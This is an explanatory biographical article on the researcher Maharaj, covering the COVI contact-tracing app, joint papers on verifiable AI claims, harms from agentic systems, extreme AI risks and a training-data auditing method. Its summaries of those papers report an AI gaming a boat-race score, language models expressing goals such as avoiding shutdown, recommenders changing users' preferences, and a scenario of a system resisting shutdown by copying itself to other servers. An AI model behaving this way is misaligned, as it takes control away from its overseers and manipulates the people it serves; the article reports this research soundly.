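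Maharaj shared lead credit for both papers with several others. Maharaj suggested using an agent-based model, an idea from ecology, and co-led development of the simulator. They also wrote most of its code for existing medical conditions and disease symptoms. As project manager for the simulator and the machine learning, they coordinated volunteers and reviewed code. They wrote the first draft of the paper on the predictor and later rewrote much of it.

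### What became of the app

COVI seemed close to release in spring 2020, when Bengio said in The Logic's *Montreal computer scientists expect to launch contact tracing app* that the first phase was about a week away. The team's *COVI White Paper* (2020), which Maharaj co-wrote, promised to keep personal information from other people, companies and governments.

The design had no central record of who had met whom. Phones exchanged encrypted messages containing one of just 16 risk levels, and users could choose whether to share data to improve the predictor. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, found the proposal "too vague" about privacy and effectiveness.

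Mila defended the app. In its launch announcement, *Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators unveil the name of their COVID-19 tracing application*, it said that COVI met all the principles that Canada's privacy commissioners had set out on 7 May. Dilhac, Bengio and Rish argued for voluntary use in *A smart and ethical contact-tracing app to fight COVID-19*. Mila also put two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, in charge of a separate organization to oversee privacy.

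This did not persuade the federal government. Patriquin (2020) reports in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* that, according to an unnamed source, officials were uncomfortable with how much data COVI would collect. The data included age, gender, location and medical history, the kind of information that was supposed to make COVI's predictions better than binary tracing. Several provinces preferred a simpler system from Apple and Google that recorded only proximity.

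Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, told Patriquin that the choice was the government's to make, and Bengio wrote in *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic* that the team respected the decision. Richard Janda, of the project's steering committee, compared COVI to Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS despite its reputation for better quality. Talks with Quebec continued, but according to IT World Canada, the province decided against a notification app for the time being, again because of privacy concerns. COVI does not appear to have been released to the public.

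The app the Canadian government chose instead, COVID Alert, ran from 31 July 2020 to 17 June 2022. Health Canada (2022) counted more than 6.9 million downloads, equal to about 18% of the population. Even if everyone who downloaded it had kept using it, adoption would have been well below 30%, the lowest level at which the COVI team had tested its predictor.

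## Work and public positions on AI risk, climate and responsible AI

Maharaj's most direct statement about AI risk is in an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The institute asks researchers why they care about "AI existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Maharaj answered with an argument from ecology.

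According to Maharaj, life on Earth has survived a huge range of conditions because it had time to adapt and because it had redundancy. In a meadow with several kinds of bee, for example, the flowers may still get pollinated if one kind disappears. Maharaj believes that people are now changing the world faster than it has ever changed while destroying much of this diversity. AI could speed up these changes in ways that people understand and control less and less.

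This is a reason to worry about speed even if nobody can predict how things would go wrong. It doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and Maharaj doesn't estimate it. They are also fairly hopeful, and see "a real possibility of doing this right if we act now".

The profile lists three research aims for the next one to five years. One is to understand how models behave on realistic data, for instance by measuring how representative a data set is or how long a system runs before it fails. Another is to develop practical methods for building AI safely, including unit tests that outside auditors could use and sandboxes that help researchers design randomized trials. The third is to define new problems for AI that serve the common good and publish first results for others to improve on. Examples include pricing the harm pollution does to bystanders and estimating how climate change will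 affect a particular person.

### The gap between goals and wishes

Part of the difficulty is telling a system what people want. Maharaj discusses this "specification gap" in the thesis, using the example of software that predicts what someone will type. Developers can train it to guess the most likely next word, but the person typing wants to communicate faster and make fewer mistakes. Software that keeps suggesting a common phrase might guess well and still be a nuisance. More serious gaps can amplify existing bias and create risks for people who are already marginalized.

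Larger models trained on more data usually get better scores, but Maharaj warns that the specification gap, bias and distributional shift grow as well. They are also hopeful that constraints that push a model towards what people want might improve its performance, because constraints on training often improve generalization, as regularization does. The thesis's experiments do not test this idea.

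Maharaj concludes that using AI responsibly requires being able to predict how a system will generalize, specify its task better, and test it before use in case the first two fail. The unit tests and sandboxes are for this testing. But unit tests take expertise to design, and for many undesirable behaviours nobody has written one.

In the thesis, Maharaj also warns that a purely technical approach will fail because much of what people know about the world is hard to turn into datasets and, in Maharaj's view, is badly under-represented in machine learning. Probability, the field's usual language, treats data as the output of random processes and has no easy way to describe context and relationships. Maharaj therefore calls for "other ways of knowing" and for involving a wider range of people earlier in the design of AI systems. Maharaj doesn't develop in the thesis what this would mean in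 practice, but takes it up in some later projects.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Maharaj has also signed several joint papers on how companies and governments should handle AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) has the most authors, with 59. Companies can easily promise that their systems are safe, secure, fair and private, but outsiders usually have no way to check. The paper analyses ten institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that would give them evidence.

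Twelve researchers, including Maharaj, summarized and updated the report for the journal *Science*. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, noted that more than 80 organizations had adopted AI ethics principles by 2019, often without explaining how they would follow them. The group proposed seven mechanisms. Four of them concern the developer's own practices:

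- "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses
- records detailed enough for an auditor to follow
- methods for explaining a system's decisions
- ways to train models without exposing personal data

The other three are independent audits, payments to people who find biases or safety flaws, and a shared record of incidents. These give outsiders the means or the motive to investigate.

Sharing incidents is difficult because each company would prefer that the others report. If a firm reports that its hiring software rejected qualified applicants, it damages its own reputation, while its competitors can avoid the same mistake. Avin and colleagues suggested that, until regulation requires reports, companies could send them anonymously to a trusted third party.

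An auditor can check a company's claim against private user data without publishing the data. But this builds trust only if people trust the auditor and a failed audit has consequences. The group also left developers' motives mostly outside the scope of its proposals, so a company could in principle pass every check and still choose to build something harmful.

The published note on author order lists Maharaj among six equal contributors, after Avin and another group of five. It doesn't specify who proposed what.

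### Systems with more agency

Maharaj's role is clearer in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which has 22 authors. Maharaj is one of three credited with major contributions to the project's direction and framing, and also made a major contribution to the writing.

The group didn't try to draw a line between agents and other software. It instead identified four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. One of its examples is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The last column of this table applies the four characteristics to such a system:

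| Characteristic | Meaning | When writing a literature review |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People set the goal but not the method | The system chooses its own searches |
| Directness of impact | The system acts without a person in between | It opens and reads papers without asking |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if pursuing a measurable objective | It tries to cover as many relevant papers as it can |
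| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time | Early findings determine what it reads next |

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. A factory robot can run for weeks without an operator, but it follows a fixed procedure and affects only the product in front of it, so Chan and colleagues call it autonomous but not agentic. They also don't use "agency" to mean consciousness or moral responsibility.

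Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems and profit from them. Chan and colleagues share the concern but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who think AI can't have agency won't notice when they are handing over their own. Treating a system as an agent also doesn't excuse its owner, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm. This is a good answer legally, but the word "agent" might still lead the public to blame the software.

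The harms they expected include slow ones that can't be seen in any single decision. For example, one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement over long periods have an incentive to change what their users want. The group supports this point by citing earlier work on hidden incentives by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

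Another harm is the loss of collective control. Separate organizations might each hand a few more decisions to AI because it is cheaper, until nobody can explain or easily reverse the overall result. Power could also concentrate among the software developers, executives and investors who control the most capable systems.

More agentic systems may also find unwelcome ways to reach their goals. In one boat-racing game, an AI trained to maximize its score drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Early evidence also suggested that further training with rewards made language models more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown. Chan and colleagues cautioned that expressing such a goal is different from pursuing it.

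Their proposed remedies include small-scale simulations before release, limits on computing power, and an agency that approves algorithms the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Systems above some threshold of agency could be banned from sectors such as health care, energy and the military. Such a ban would require a way to measure agency, which the group listed as future work.

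Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that scaling up existing methods would probably make AI appreciably more agentic, though they did not claim that a large jump was imminent. They were answering the objection, reasonable at the time, that such systems were still far off. AI has since become more agentic, and quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some kinds of task that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time.

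### Extreme risks and present harms

Maharaj took a stronger public position in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper they co-authored with 24 others. *Science* published it in May 2024. Their co-authors included computer scientists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Maharaj is listed thirteenth, so the paper is good evidence of what they were willing to endorse but not of which demands matter most to them.

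Bengio and colleagues warned that AI better than people at many critical tasks might arrive within that decade or the next. They described two ways people could permanently lose control of it. In one, a system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend and resists attempts to stop it, for example by copying itself to other servers. In the other, which requires no resistance from the system, companies and armies hand it more and more decisions because checking its work is slow and expensive, and those that keep checking fall behind their competitors.

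They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but thought the small amount of previous work was a reason to expect progress.

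They made more detailed demands of governments, saying that regulators should protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and monitor the use of supercomputers. Regulators should also require developers of the most powerful models to give outside auditors access from the start of development, including to the models' inner workings. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to require licences and to halt development. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should face few hurdles.

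The group also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers. A test can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but a model that fails the test may still succeed with a different prompt or after further training. Developers should therefore have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable, as aviation and medical device companies already do.

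People disagree about how fast AI will improve, so Bengio and colleagues proposed strict rules that take effect automatically when models reach certain abilities. If progress is slow, the rules don't apply. Until such laws exist, the group said, companies should commit publicly to specific safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Tying safety measures to abilities is a sensible way to get agreement between people with different forecasts, but it relies on tests that detect a dangerous ability in time, and the group considered the existing tests unreliable.

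Critics often object that talk of extreme risks draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues answered that the choice isn't "either/or", because present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. Their own demands partly support this, since an auditor with full access to a model can look for racial bias as well as hacking ability, and the research they wanted funded includes methods for reducing bias.

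However, even with shared solutions, a regulator with limited staff would have to choose which systems to prioritize. The group wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful models, but many of the algorithms that already treat people unfairly are much simpler.

By late 2026, companies and governments had partly met some of the demands. A California law from September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and the next month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. These arrangements are voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require them. No major company appears to have committed a third of its AI research budget to safety. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still calling for a global framework.

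Maharaj has continued this work since moving to HEC Montréal. They helped plan the April 2025 conference in Singapore that led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues. The paper divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use.

### Finding problems in training data

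Outside scrutiny also depends on practical tools, because nobody can check millions of training examples by hand. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to pick out the examples most worth checking. Maharaj is third of the five authors. Like the 2017 memorization study, the method relies on differences in how networks learn different kinds of example.

The method starts with probes, which are small sets of examples whose type the researchers know. Siddiqui and colleagues used 250 training examples of each type. Some were typical or atypical images, and others had random labels, added noise or other defects. They trained a network on the probes and the rest of the data together, and recorded its loss on every example after each epoch. An ordinary photograph of a school bus quickly gets a low loss, whereas one labelled "banana" keeps a high loss for much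 longer.

To classify an unknown example, the method finds the 20 probes whose losses changed most like the example's during training. If 14 of them have random labels and six are atypical, the method estimates a 70% chance that the example is mislabelled and a 30% chance that it is atypical. This distinction is useful because deleting every difficult example would also remove correct but unusual ones.

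The method correctly identified the type of about 82% of test examples when limited to the four types that are easiest to tell apart, and about 78% with all six. It also found mislabelled and ambiguous photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection.

The group then used the method to correct labels during training. The network learned from a mixture of the original label and its own prediction, with more weight on the prediction when the label looked wrong. With extremely noisy labels on CIFAR-10, the network reached about 59% accuracy, compared with 47% for a method designed specifically for label errors. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, accuracy fell to 16.5% and 6.5% respectively.

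In another experiment, the group trained the network only on examples that looked correctly labelled but that it hadn't yet learned. Training was about ten times faster than with randomly chosen examples. The method also matched or beat an existing one at finding members of minority groups in a data set, which matters because a model can fail on them despite high average accuracy.

The method's main weakness is that it can't separate two types of example if their learning curves are nearly the same. Siddiqui and colleagues tested it only on images. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, chose the work for a talk in 2023 and listed it as a "top 25% paper".

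### Climate, ecology and other kinds of knowledge

Maharaj is a founding member of Climate Change AI, which promotes the use of machine learning against climate change and runs summer schools on the subject. In the thesis, Maharaj credits David Rolnick with "planting the seed" for it.

Rolnick is also first author of *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, which surveys problems that machine learning could help with, from running electricity grids to managing disasters, and recommends working with experts from other fields. Maharaj, one of its 22 authors, wrote the chapter on tools for society, according to *Not Cool Ep 17* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode in which they discussed it.

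The survey is mainly a guide to where machine learning might be useful, so it can't show how much these uses would reduce emissions. In the thesis, Maharaj also acknowledges that deep learning has done best where large, tidy data sets are easy to collect and the conditions of use resemble the training data, and that climate and environmental problems often meet neither condition.

Maharaj runs the ERRATA lab at Mila. The name stands for "Ecological Risk & Responsible AI; Theory and Practice", and reflects Maharaj's interest in ecology and the concern for testing throughout the earlier research. "Errata" also means a list of corrections in a book, and the lab's motto is "learning from mistakes".

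Maharaj also belongs to Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme that explores how Indigenous knowledge could shape AI. According to MUTEK, Maharaj is increasingly interested in bringing traditional ecological knowledge into modelling with the participation of the people who hold it. Communities have built up this knowledge of plants, animals and land over generations. For instance, a community might know that a river's fish now arrive later than they used to, even if no scientist has recorded it.

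MUTEK also lists "anticolonial AI" among Maharaj's research topics. The term usually refers to efforts to stop AI from repeating colonial patterns, such as taking a community's knowledge without its consent. These interests make the thesis's call for "other ways of knowing" somewhat more concrete, but they are newer and less developed than Maharaj's research on generalization. At the MUTEK forum in August 2025, Maharaj presented a case study called "Responsible AI for Ecological Issues".
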